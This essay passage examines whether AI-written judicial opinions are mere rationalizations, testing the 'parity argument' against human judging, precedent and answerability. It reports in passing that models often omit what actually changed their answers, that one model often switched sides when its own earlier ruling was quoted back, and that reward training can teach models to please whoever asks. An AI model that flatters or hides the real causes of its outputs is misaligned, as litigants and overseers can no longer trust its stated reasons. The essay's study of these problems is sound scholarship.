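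A clerk who can't find sound reasons for a judge's decision can tell the judge that the opinion "won't write." Re argues that AI will make this rarer, because a writing tool can produce a plausible opinion for almost any view, including a weak one. A judge who uses the tool in place of a clerk also loses an assistant with independent judgment. She gets used to having her first instructions carried out at once, without any resistance that might make her reconsider. The tool is unlikely to provide that resistance unprompted, since asking for reasons hardly affected the decisions of the models that Katz and Zamir tested.

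Judge Newsom's trampoline case shows how a court could lose the check that writing provides. He kept looking because he couldn't put his gut feeling into words. A drafting tool could have turned that feeling into several fluent paragraphs in seconds, and he might have stopped there.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that people accept judicial opinions largely because an opinion represents the work of reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion. Language models can now produce persuasive legal prose without that work. When they reexamined published experiments on using models to interpret legal texts, including Newsom's, they found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could change the answer, often enough to change who would win. If a tool will write a good opinion for the landlord on one run and for the tenant on the next,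 a judge learns nothing about her result from the tool's ability to write an opinion supporting it.

She may not know this has happened, since some federal judges don't know how their staff use AI. A judge who doesn't know can't tell whether a draft reads smoothly because the argument is strong or because the AI tool writes well.

Re thinks the technology could also help judges deliberate. It can find arguments that the lawyers missed, which would help most when one side has a weak lawyer, and it can point out flaws in a draft. He thinks much depends on when judges use it. A judge who asks for the strongest version of each side before she makes up her mind may find the case harder than it first appeared. The worst approach is to make a snap decision and then tell the tool to defend it, and Re expects many judges to take this easier path. He suggests that a rule might keep judges from using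 powerful writing tools until they have grappled with the opposing arguments in the lawyers' briefs. Some courts already do something similar by waiting until after oral argument to draft, although others draft first.

Re also imagines a rule under which a neutrally tested AI tool would write a dissent to every opinion and circulate it before the court decides. This would matter most for trial judges, who have no colleagues to dissent. He concedes that readers of two excellent opposing arguments might side with whichever they happened to read first or last.

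Liu's experiments support the first proposal better than the second. The judges in the robbery case wrote arguments for each verdict in their own words before they decided. Reading a machine's dissent takes much less effort, and a judge can skim it. A rule requiring her to have "grappled" with the other side would also be nearly impossible to enforce. A court could instead require her to write a page in favor of the losing party before she opened the drafting tool, and to keep that page in the file.

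## The parity argument, premise by premise

A judge who has to argue the losing side's case before she opens a drafting tool might ask why machine-written reasons need such precautions when human opinions are rationalizations too. The parity argument turns her question into a defense of machine reasons:

1. Human judicial opinions are often rationalizations.
2. Courts and the public accept them as adequate anyway.
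3. Machine-written reasons are rationalizations to no greater degree.
4. Like cases deserve like treatment.
5. So being a rationalization is no ground for rejecting machine-written reasons.

The conclusion is modest, since someone could accept it and still oppose using models as judges because they invent citations or might be hacked.

### What its supporters have claimed

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues complained of a double standard. Regulators wanted software to reveal its inner workings, but human officials only had to give reasons, which may be post-hoc rationalizations that conceal motives the officials hardly know about. A judge, for example, may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it, and higher courts rarely disturb her use of discretion or her view of a witness. One of their targets was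 a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which had said that no AI system should substantially affect people's lives without a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. No judge could give a full explanation if it had to include what went on inside the decider.

But Zerilli and colleagues wrote about programs such as those that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and weren't defending machine-written opinions. They support a legal right to an explanation, and they want explanations in the terms people use with each other, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. For example, we can explain why Mary stays home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons.

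One of the explanations they recommend is that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if he had done at most 10% of his driving at night. Anyone with access to the program can check this by changing his record and running the program again. But a language model can write in an opinion that the deadline decided the case even if nobody has changed the deadline to see whether the outcome changes. The argument about double standards is therefore a much stronger reason to give the landlord the results of such a test than to give him a written opinion.

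In June 2024, Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in every argued case the Supreme Court had decided so far that term. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his report that the model decided 27 of 37 cases the same way the Court did, and that in the other ten he frequently found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. From these results, he concluded that Claude could already do a justice's job. But the model matched the Court 73% of the time, the same rate someone would have achieved the following term by answering "reverse" in every case.

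A year later, Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions that the justices had asked him in a real case, and announced that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, found many of the answers plausible, though Claude sometimes missed the point of a question and the audio took a lot of editing. None of this depends on what judges' opinions are like. If Unikowsky is right, Claude's opinions escape the quality charge, and the other three charges remain open. (A gift for advocacy is also exactly what worries people who think that models write reasons to fit a result.)

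Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) claims more than parity. It is the edited text of a debating speech by Zoe McCallum, a media lawyer, who jokingly credits it to Claude and adds that the views aren't necessarily hers or Claude's. McCallum says that judgments are "mostly constructed after the fact" and that judges' reasons don't always track their thinking. She hopes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, might one day let a model's reasons track its processing better than a judge's reasons track her thinking. She concedes that the field is contested. Her claim is a forecast, so it can't support premise 3 today.

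### One argument for each charge

The first premise seems safe because "rationalization" can refer to four different charges, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the others. The parity argument works only if the word has the same meaning throughout, and the argument's strength depends on which meaning that is.

If "rationalization" means only that the reasons came after the decision, the parity argument works. Hutcheson said this about his own hard cases, and it is true of any model that gives its verdict before its reasons. But the argument refutes only a critic who objects to the order itself. Liu's motorcycle experiment suggests that the order can change verdicts. If so, the remedy is to make both judges and models reason first, which is hardly a defense of either.

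If "rationalization" means that the reasons are bad, the second premise is false. Nobody accepts bad reasons as adequate, and appeal courts exist partly to reject them. If it means that the writer doesn't believe the reasons, the first premise lacks evidence. Jerome Frank knew one judge who deliberately found the facts against a litigant, but nobody has shown that judges often do this.

That leaves the charge that the stated reasons didn't cause the decision, which is the one most critics of AI judges have in mind. The first premise has some support here. In the visa case, the defendant's story changed at least 16 rulings in 100, but that problem split the judges almost evenly, and the experiment about water in the desert found no political effect on judges. "Often" is too strong for judging in general, though it may be right for close cases. A defender could weaken the premise to "sometimes",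 but the argument would then depend more on premise 3, because a judge whose reasons sometimes leave out the real cause is better than a machine whose reasons usually do.

People who dislike the idea of AI judges don't always dispute the first premise. In *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) replies to McCallum that human judgment picks up on countless variations between cases, even ones that people can't name or offer as an explanation. That may be true, but a judge who responds to things she can't name, perhaps including a landlord's sneer, will also leave them out of her opinion.

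### Accepted until somebody finds out

People accept a judicial opinion on the assumption that nothing improper produced it, and they usually stop accepting it if they learn otherwise. Grimmelmann and colleagues list several American judges who faced sanctions for flipping coins. One flipped a coin to decide which parent would have custody at Christmas, and another did so to set the length of a sentence. Each judge could presumably have written a respectable opinion for either result, but that did not excuse the coin flip.

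Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine a judge who writes a flawless opinion after letting her pet octopus pick the winner. The octopus chooses between two boxes of food, as Paul the octopus famously did to predict soccer results. They say that discovering this would undermine the decision's status as legal reasoning at all. They contrast the judge with a mathematician who credits a correct proof to a divine message, because the proof is still valid.

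If a judge decides a case by rolling dice, as Rabelais's Judge Bridlegoose did, the method matters to the losing side only where the law allows either result. A landlord who owes $1,200 for missing an agreed deadline still owes it if the judge rolled dice, but one who lost a close case that way deserves a new hearing.

So people accept opinions that nobody has exposed as rationalizations, and premise 2 is wrong to say that they accept rationalizations. But defenders can fairly reply that people who have read the visa experiment, which Wistrich and colleagues published in 2015, still rely on judicial opinions. A finding about judges in general apparently doesn't discredit any particular opinion. By the same standard, the finding that models often omit what changed their answers shouldn't discredit a particular machine-written opinion. That opinion should stand until someone shows that an improper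 factor changed the result, and the losing side should get access to the model to try to show this.

People may be wrong to accept human opinions as readily as they do. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how human deciders think. If that is why the public trusts judicial opinions, its trust is partly mistaken and therefore a poor reason to trust machines.

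People can also be satisfied by uninformative reasons. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which people waiting for a photocopier were more willing to let someone go ahead of them if he said it was "because I have to make copies". This is a problem for Volokh's proposal in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) to choose AI judges by how persuasive their opinions are, although his panel of experts should be harder to satisfy than the people in the study.

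A defender can repair premise 2 by dropping the appeal to what people accept. Somebody has to decide whether the tenant gets her deposit, every available decision-maker is imperfect, and human opinions are adequate because for centuries nobody had anything better. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that the choice between human and AI decision-makers is always comparative. This defense of human opinions is reasonable, but it makes the parity argument depend entirely on how machines compare with humans.

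### What a persuasive opinion used to show

Nobody has compared, on the same set of cases, how often judges' and models' stated reasons leave out the real cause, so premise 3 is a guess. Grimmelmann and colleagues object to it on other grounds. When a student writes a cogent exam, the teacher infers that she has mastered the subject, because other explanations, such as random typing, are absurd. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Now the student might plausibly have used a language model, and at least two of the three have stopped giving take-home exams. Readers of judicial opinions similarly inferred that a writer who argued well about the law had worked through it, and Grimmelmann and colleagues think language models have weakened that inference too.

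The same polished opinion can become much weaker evidence of careful work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all opinions come from careful work, and that careful work produces a polished opinion 90% of the time and careless work 10% of the time. A reader of a polished opinion can then be 90% sure that careful work produced it, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If a drafting tool raises the rate for careless work to 85%, her confidence should fall to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.425), or about 51%, which is barely above the 50% she would assume before reading the opinion.

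A realist might answer that opinions were never good evidence of how judges decide. It's true that a cogent opinion was only weak evidence that the judge had decided for the reasons it gave. But Grimmelmann and colleagues are mostly describing a different inference. Before language models, a cogent opinion was fairly good evidence that somebody competent, perhaps a clerk, had understood the dispute and found an argument that holds up, much as an exam shows that a student knows the material but not why she holds her views. The realists didn't refute this second inference, but language models have made it less reliable.

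Human judges' clerks can use the same tools, so a polished opinion with a judge's name on it is also weaker evidence than it was five years ago. To that extent, the third premise is becoming true, but for the bad reason that human opinions are getting harder to tell from machine ones.

Grimmelmann and colleagues give an example to show that a model will argue for anything. If asked for an opinion that favors the defendant and refers as often as possible to the films of Steven Spielberg, the model will write one. But that shows what a model does when somebody dictates the result. A model that has to say which side should win may be doing something else, and we can't tell from its prose whether it is. Its rulings on altered versions of the case file would be better evidence, unless one assumes, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi does, that correlations could never amount to reasons.

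Unikowsky thinks such evidence would be easy to get by giving an AI the briefs from a few hundred cases and comparing its decisions with the courts'. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that he conflates three abilities: reaching the court's result, sounding reasonable and actually reasoning. A dog that matched the courts' results often enough by choosing between bowls would have the first ability, but it would not be fit to judge. Unikowsky also suggests that if one AI decided every case, a random ideological factor could restore some of the variety that different judges provide. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that this variety is valuable because judges approach a case differently, and randomly varying the results would not reproduce those different approaches.

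Unikowsky's ten disagreements with the Supreme Court needed a control. He could also have asked Claude to write the best opinion for the Court's side in each case. If he had found those opinions just as convincing, his first impression would show only that Claude writes well.

The best reply to all this is that nobody has to trust a model's prose, because a court could test the model on altered case files instead. If insults, lost jobs and sick relatives moved the model's rulings by less than one percentage point, that would be better evidence about what causes the rulings than any opinion provides about a judge. Grimmelmann and colleagues think AI-generated text could come to deserve weight in law through experimental validation or adversarial testing. They also think lawyers and judges can already use it for its rhetoric, for instance to find the best counterargument to a draft. But they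 deny that anyone has yet done enough testing to justify using models to interpret law or decide cases.

However, a defender who relies on tests is no longer making the parity argument. The test results would give the landlord good grounds to trust the ruling even if the accompanying opinion were entirely a rationalization.

### Equal treatment can raise the standard

The fourth premise allows equalizing in either direction. If judges' opinions hide the causes of their decisions and people tolerate it, a legislature could tolerate the same from machines or stop tolerating it from judges. Zerilli and colleagues say that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who decides. For sensitive decisions, such as parole, they want strict auditing, which might include independent reviews and annual reports. Applying that standard evenly would mean auditing judges too. A court system could regularly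 give its judges invented cases with one irrelevant detail changed, as Wistrich and colleagues did, and publish how much the change affected their rulings. The parity argument gives judges no reason to refuse such tests.

Judges and machines may also not be alike in the relevant way. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are as opaque as AI systems but thinks their opacity is less dangerous. What goes on unseen in human deciders is stable, much the same from one person to the next, and fairly safe. No official will secretly conclude that the universe should become paper clips, which some writers fear an AI might do. Hill's more practical worry is that AI systems will discriminate in new ways and find new ways to hide it. (Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend holding algorithms to a higher standard in some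 situations.)

Hill's point fits courts quite well. Courts have long dealt with bribes, grudges and family ties, and they have rules against all of them. They have no rule for a judge who changes sides because someone quoted her own earlier ruling back to her, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Suttle and Lillis's trials. But judges are less uniform than Hill suggests. Zambrano's programs learned individual French judges' habits and then did poorly when applied to their colleagues, whereas two copies of one model differ less than any two judges. Hill's objection is strong against a model released last month, but it would be much weaker against one that courts had kept unchanged and studied for ten years, and he comes close to saying so.

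Zerilli and colleagues make two concessions that matter more now than when they wrote. They accept a stricter standard for machines if machines become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They also say that a greater potential for transparency might justify a double standard, but they set this aside because, as far as they knew, nobody had claimed that machines had that potential. McCallum now makes that claim. If she is right about interpretability, courts may demand more disclosure from a model because it can provide more, so her case for machines undercuts the complaint about double standards.

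Companies now train language models with rewards, which can teach a model to please whoever is asking. This weakens another of their arguments, that machines don't need the threat of dismissal or disgrace because nothing can tempt a machine to misbehave.

### Two identical opinions

In a hypothetical example, two towns have the same deposit statute and the same dispute. The landlord swears that he gave the tenant a list of damage on day twenty-five, and she denies it. He also argues that the statute's thirty-day limit for the list starts when he gets the keys back, which would make his later list timely. The tenant says it starts on moving day. No higher court has ruled on the question. A judge decides the case in one town, and a model decides it in the other. Their opinions match word for word: "I do not believe the landlord. The thirty days run from moving day. The tenant recovers $1,200."

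The legal argument is equally good in both towns. If moving day is the wrong starting point, it is wrong in both, so a reader who cares only about the quality of the reasons has no reason to prefer one town's argument over the other's.

"I do not believe the landlord" is different, because the judge watched him testify, while the model read a transcript or perhaps processed a video. The usual reason for deferring to a trial judge's findings is that she saw the witnesses, and that wouldn't protect a finding made from a transcript the appeal court can read too. Seeing the witnesses may not make the judge more accurate, though. McCallum compares judging credibility from a witness's face to reading tea leaves. The model's finding might therefore be more accurate and still deserve less deference on appeal.

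The texts also don't show what the judge or the model would have decided if the file had been slightly different. Only the landlord in the town that uses the model has much chance of finding out, by testing the model on altered files. Whether this difference favors the judge or the model depends on what the tests would show.

Only the judge's opinion currently has legal force. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare judicial opinions with jury verdicts, which come without reasons. A coin flip could produce the same verdict, but people respect the jury's because of how jurors reach it. That explains why the model's opinion has no authority now. It doesn't show that a legislature would be wrong to grant it some, because public attitudes might follow a change in the law. People who reject machine opinions because the public would reject them need to explain why the public would be right.

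Apart from anything the judge's signature commits her to in later cases, the last difference is who chose the moving-day reading. The statute permits both readings, so somebody had to decide whether to favor tenants who need their money or landlords who can't yet get in to inspect the floor. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper arguing that, in hard cases, AI moves this kind of political choice out of the courtroom and into the design and governance of the system. In the first town, an official with legal authority to choose did so after hearing both sides. In the second, the choice came from training data and instructions selected by people who had never heard of either party.

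Eric Alston and William Lehr believe this will remain true however capable AI becomes. They seem right about where the choice happens, but that needn't always count against the machine. A judge's leanings also come from an education and a career that the landlord had no part in, and she may not be able to describe those leanings. If a legislature wrote the model's instructions and published them, the landlord could read them before renting out the apartment and learn that doubtful deadlines favor the tenant. If a company wrote them and kept them secret, he would have lost because of a policy that nobody with public authority had adopted, and the opinion wouldn't mention it.

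## How opinions bind later decisions and expose judges to criticism

When the judge in the first town writes that the thirty days run from moving day, she also tells the town's next landlord how she will count his days, and he can point to her opinion if she counts them differently. Some people reject the parity argument for this reason. They can admit that a judge often composes her reasons after deciding, and even that something other than those reasons led to her decision. In their view, the opinion matters because it commits the court to decide later cases on the same grounds and gives critics something to attack. If they are right, a model's opinions could be as faithful as a judge's and still be worth less.

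### Why a reason reaches beyond its case

Frederick Schauer set out the idea that giving a reason commits the person who gives it in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one whenever rain is forecast. A reason is almost always more general than the result it supports. In 1957, for example, California's highest court rejected a claim over a boy who had suffocated under a sand pile. The claim relied on a rule that makes landowners liable for hazards that attract children. The court explained why sand piles in general fall outside that rule, so in effect it also decided against parents whose children had not yet been hurt.

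An opinion affects more later cases when the court also explains the principle behind its reason. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on contraceptives. It explained that such bans invade a right to privacy. Lawyers could then argue from privacy in cases that did not involve contraceptives, most famously *Roe v. Wade*, on abortion.

Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on the reason, so it is wrong to drop it just because it becomes inconvenient, though something more important can outweigh it. A man who tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children can expect the friend to bring up another charity that does the same. He may refuse to give to it, perhaps because he has run out of money, but he owes the friend an answer. Lawyers call a decision unprincipled when the court is unwilling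 to apply its reason to anyone else.

A later judge who agrees with the earlier reasoning doesn't need the precedent. The commitment shows only when she would prefer a different result.

### A convenient reason and the next landlord

Suppose the landlord who sneered takes his case to an appeals court, whose published opinions bind the trial courts below it. He admits that his list was eleven days late but asks the court to excuse the delay because it did the tenant no harm. He argues his own case and sneers at the judges too. They want him to lose, and they choose the most convenient reason. They write that the deadline has no exceptions, because people have to be able to count the days and know their legal position.

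Two years later, the same judges hear the appeal of the landlord who sent his list late because he was unconscious in a hospital. They pity him, but the tenant's lawyer reads their own sentence back to them. They could try to distinguish the cases by pointing out that the first landlord was able to send his list on time. That difference is real but has no bearing on the reason they gave, since a landlord's being unconscious doesn't make it easier for his tenant to count the days. They could admit that they went too far the first time, though the first landlord would presumably read that admission. Or they could follow the sentence and order this landlord to return the $1,200.

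If the judges in the second case follow the stated reason, it decides that case even though it had no effect on the first. The charge that the reason did not cause the decision is true of the first opinion, but it does not describe that opinion's effect on later cases. The sentence stating the reason may also apply to people other than landlords. If a tenant whom the judges would like to help sues one day after the time limit for her claim, her landlord can quote that sentence against her.

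The first landlord still lost because he sneered, and the second lost $1,200 to a rule nobody had thought about carefully. When courts commit to their stated reasons, they carry bad ones into later cases as readily as good ones. The benefit of commitment has to come mostly in advance, from judges who choose their words carefully because they know those words will bind them later. These judges could have written only that eleven days is too long for a landlord with no excuse. Schauer points out that a court may give a narrow reason to limit what it commits itself to, but that this gives everyone else less guidance.

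A court can also keep its options so open that it hardly commits itself. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), California's highest court let a mother who had watched a car kill her daughter sue the driver for her shock. It listed considerations for later courts to weigh, and Justice Burke complained in dissent that they gave little guidance. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, observes that critics can make this objection to any precedent too indeterminate to apply. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has generalized the objection, arguing that courts have a duty always to formulate a general norm. In 1989, the California court turned its considerations into firm requirements and ruled against a mother who had reached the scene after the accident.

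Commitments also help critics find the hidden causes of decisions. Suppose the appeals court excuses a polite landlord's late list a month after it refused to excuse the rude landlord's. Neither opinion mentions manners, but anyone who compares them will start to wonder whether manners affected the decisions.

### What critics can do to a judge

Answerability means that others can challenge a person's reasons and that the person must respond or bear consequences. Judges are answerable to several kinds of critics, most of whom can do them very little harm.

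A dissenting judge has no power over the author of the majority opinion, but has read the same briefs and publishes objections that the author usually has to answer in print. Re cites Judge Patricia Wald, who reported that judges compromise to avoid dissents. The threat of a dissent can therefore improve an opinion before it is published.

A higher court can cancel a ruling, but the judge keeps her job and her salary. For judges on the federal appeals courts, even that is a remote risk. In its 2006 term, by Schauer's count, the Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions. (Both numbers have fallen since.)

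Scholars can only embarrass a judge, but they have the advantage of being able to read many opinions together and show that the stated rule doesn't fit the results, as Herman Oliphant did with promises not to compete. Criticism of this kind depends on somebody reading the opinions. Re repeats a joke that Judge Douglas Ginsburg heard from a colleague when he was new on the bench, that the only people who read an opinion are the two lawyers and the winning lawyer's mother.

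Legislatures can change the law a court has announced, although an ordinary statute can't undo a ruling on what the Constitution requires. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Lilly Ledbetter had complained too late about unequal pay, because the deadline ran from her employer's original decisions about her pay and did not start again with each paycheck. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called on Congress to correct this, and Congress did so in 2009. The majority had explained how it read the deadline, so Congress knew exactly what to correct.

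Disciplinary bodies can impose the harshest penalties on judges, including removal in some states, but they punish misconduct and hardly ever bad reasoning. Grimmelmann and colleagues list coin-flipping judges, including one in Louisiana who faced sanctions in 1976 merely for pretending to decide defendants' guilt that way. A judge who privately decided a case by coin flip and then wrote a careful opinion would be unlikely to face discipline.

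Reputation matters most to judges who are seeking election or promotion. Senators may quote an opinion at a confirmation hearing many years after the judge wrote it. But a judge who worries about her reputation may write mainly to look safe to her superiors rather than to explain to the losing party why he lost.

None of these critics can question the judge under oath about whether the sneer mattered. American courts generally don't let litigants ask a judge how she reached a decision, and a judge whose ruling is under appeal doesn't file a reply. Since her critics work from the text, they can attack a bad argument much more easily than a hidden motive. Katz and Zamir note that people expect judges to stay closer to the law when written reasons make them accountable. If they do, it is probably because they anticipate criticism while they write, which is hard to observe.

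### Reasons that courts drop or never give

A realist would answer that courts escape their commitments whenever they want to. Schauer takes those commitments seriously, but he supplies some of the best evidence for the realist's view. Courts don't have to follow dicta, and because every reason is broader than its case strictly needs, a later judge can call almost any reason dictum. In 1916, Benjamin Cardozo wrote the opinion that let a man sue Buick over a defective car he had bought from a dealer. His reason covered manufacturers in general, though he could have limited it to carmakers or, absurdly, to Buicks. In a 2007 Supreme Court case about race and school assignments, the majority and the dissent each accused the other of relying on dicta. Schauer thinks a judge is likely to call a statement a holding if she already wants to follow it and dictum if she doesn't.

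Sometimes a court stops mentioning a reason it once gave. *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) concerned private agreements not to sell homes to Black buyers. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains only the state, so the Supreme Court reasoned that a state acts when its courts enforce a private agreement. But courts also enforce wills, contracts and the law of trespass, and the justices were not willing to extend this reasoning to all of them. In 1955, Massachusetts courts enforced a will that required an heir to marry someone of "the Hebrew faith" to inherit. When civil rights protesters appealed their trespass convictions for sit-ins, the Supreme Court avoided *Shelley*.

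Courts have followed other reasons in later cases. In a 1992 case about radioactive waste, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the federal government may not compel states to enact or administer a federal regulatory program. In 2018, the Court relied on that principle to strike down a federal law that kept states from legalizing sports betting. Schauer adds that even when a lawyer can dismiss a court's earlier words as dicta, she has to spend time explaining them away, while her opponent only has to quote them. The experiments in which precedent had little visible effect on judges suggest that this burden is often light, but it was heavier when the Supreme Court abandoned *Roe* in 2022, because the Court had to do so openly and defend itself against a dissent.

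The bigger problem for the reply is that most rulings contain no reasons that could bind anyone. Trial judges routinely say only "sustained", "overruled" or "motion denied". Schauer describes how federal appeals courts save time on easy cases by announcing some rulings from the bench, issuing others as one-line orders, and writing brief "unpublished" opinions that don't count as precedent. Most of these opinions are now available online, despite the name.

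A federal appeals court briefly tried to end the practice of treating unpublished opinions as nonbinding. Faye Anastasoff wanted a tax refund, but her claim had arrived one day late. The court had already rejected the same argument she was making in an unpublished 1992 opinion, and she replied that such opinions aren't binding. In 2000, three judges held that they are, because the Constitution doesn't let a court choose which of its decisions to be bound by. The full court withdrew that ruling within months, after the government had paid her.

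Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and courts typically forbid them to, even when a verdict sends someone to prison. Schauer compares this to the secret ballot, and adds that twelve people would find it very hard to agree on a set of reasons. A verdict also doesn't bind later juries, so nobody needs to know which other cases its reasons would cover.

Jury verdicts bind people without stated reasons, so a decision does not need reasons to be binding. The narrower claim still holds that courts that make law for later cases have to give reasons, which then constrain them to some extent. This covers published appellate opinions but not much else. A dispute over a $1,200 deposit would more likely end in a local court with a one-line judgment. A model that took over such cases would mostly replace unexplained judgments, and its defenders could fairly say that an explanation, along with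 a right to a new hearing before a judge, would be an improvement.

### Whether a model can be held to its reasons

A model can state a general reason. If the model in the second town writes that the thirty days run from moving day, landlords there can plan around that rule as well as landlords in the first town can, provided its next ruling is consistent with this one.

The company may replace the model in the spring, and the new version may start counting when the landlord gets his keys back. The new version has promised nothing, but neither has the successor to a retiring judge, who follows the court's earlier opinions because the rules of precedent require it. The commitment belongs to the court more than to the person. A legislature could likewise require a model to follow its town's published rulings. The court would put the relevant rulings in every file and test each new version on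 old cases before using it. GPT-4o's rulings in the war crimes appeal suggest that following precedent may be one of the easier parts of judging for a machine.

Deciding what counts as following an earlier reason is harder. Suppose the town has published 10,000 rulings and a new version of the model decides 1% of those cases differently. Somebody then has to check, in each of those 100 cases, whether the old version was wrong, the new version is wrong, or the stated reason never settled the matter. The new version can't do this reliably, because its own reading of the reasons is in doubt. Somebody also needs the power to overrule earlier reasons, or the model would make unconscious landlords pay forever. That power needs limits, because a model that could abandon any reason at will would not be committed to anything.

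A model's opinion gives critics at least as much material as a judge's does. A higher court can reverse it, a legislature can override it, and scholars can rerun the model on altered case files. But there is no judge to mind the criticism. A model has no career to protect, and a reversal doesn't affect its next ruling unless somebody retrains it or adds the reversal to its files.

The consequences could fall on the company that supplies the model or on the official who chose it. A company that might lose its contract with a whole court system may well care more about reversals than a judge with life tenure does. But it would care about the error rate, and would have no particular reason to explain to one landlord why his thirty days started on moving day, even if it knew why.

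### When anyone can order a good opinion

Re also worries that machine-written reasons may become so easy to produce that everyone stops paying attention to legal reasons. Legal systems have always relied on persuasive argument being scarce. Lawyers take years to train and hours to build a case, so fighting against clear law is expensive. If anyone can get a persuasive opinion for either side, people may conclude that reading opinions is a waste of time. Re expects they would look instead at who voted for a ruling, which interest groups applaud it and what trusted commentators think will follow from it. Courts would then look much like legislatures. Easy cases might also become hard, because the side with the weaker case could afford arguments sophisticated enough to confuse a judge.

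Re considers it at least as likely that reasons will lose their value as that either of two other outcomes will occur. In one, both sides always have excellent arguments, so the better position becomes obvious. In the other, each political camp gets flawless opinions written to its own taste and trusts no others. A study Re cites offers a little evidence that reasons could lose their value. AI-written messages in favor of vaccination were effective, but people valued them less when they knew an AI had written them.

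This is a good argument about persuasion but a weaker one about commitment. A promise typed in two seconds is as binding as one that took a week to write, as long as somebody holds the promisor to it. If a machine had written that the deadline has no exceptions, the tenant's lawyer could still have quoted that sentence in the hospital case. The number of opinions would be a bigger problem. If every ruling came with a thousand-word opinion that counted as precedent, lawyers could find support for anything and no single reason would constrain anyone. Courts already avoid a mild version of this problem by not treating most of their rulings as precedent.

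Re suggests that judges may respond by giving up AI writing tools, and might even go back to ruling aloud after a public hearing, to keep the authority that comes from authorship. People still admire chess grandmasters, after all, even though computers beat them. The comparison doesn't help judges much, because a litigant who wrongly loses his case can't enjoy a brilliant opinion the way a spectator can enjoy a brilliant move that turns out to be a mistake.

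### A human author as a legal requirement

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, thinks the duty to give reasons limits how much of a court's work a machine may do, according to the abstract of his article in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). In his view, a court has authority to bind the parties only if it gives a justification that is specific to their case, that others can review, and that a human judge "has authored and can defend". He proposes a standard under which AI may support a decision, but not substitute for one, and the test is whether human-authored reasoning remains the operative legal act.

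*State v. Loomis*, one of the cases De Oliveira discusses, shows how hard that line is to enforce. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court let sentencing judges consider a program's score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The score could not determine the sentence, and the judge had to give other reasons that independently supported the sentence. A judge can nearly always find such reasons. If the score moved her from three years to five, her explanation could look the same as that of a judge who had ignored it.

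De Oliveira's requirement is also stricter than any that courts now follow. Juries bind people without giving any justification, and clerks write most American opinions, so few judges could say they authored theirs. The demand that a judge be able to defend the reasons in an opinion is easier to support, because it makes criticizing her worthwhile.

Other opponents of AI judges argue that deciding a case can't be separated from justifying the decision. A judge who will have to justify her ruling must exclude any result she can't justify, and must decide by the same standards she will later cite. So whoever decides should also actively give the reasons. If a court let the landlord inspect its model or rerun his file, he would have to interpret what he found himself, whereas a judge has to explain her ruling in words he can follow. This is a fair objection to giving him test results instead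 of reasons, and he ought to get both. It is a weaker argument for excluding machines, because it compares them with an ideal judge. The judge who ruled against him for sneering did not decide by the standard she later cited, and her judgment still cost him $1,200.

A human judge who adopts a model's draft supplies most of what the model lacks. She commits herself to its reasons, critics know whom to blame, and she will have to answer for those reasons when a later litigant quotes them to her. Courts have long accepted judges adopting drafts written by their clerks. But this works only if the judge has time to understand what she signs. A judge who signs 200 drafts in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, and would be formally answerable for reasons she had barely read.

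Eric Posner's wish for a human to flip the coin in close cases, "so we can argue about it", is also about answerability. In the same lecture, the University of Chicago Law School reports, he described judges as part of an "enormously complex institutional structure", in which courts work within hierarchies and respond to political and social pressure. When the law allows either result, a losing landlord can't prove that the judge made a mistake, but he can still try to persuade her to read the statute differently next time, or persuade her colleagues or the legislature. He can also argue about a model's choice, but he has to argue with whoever selects and instructs the model, and he will get much of what Posner wants only if they listen to objections.
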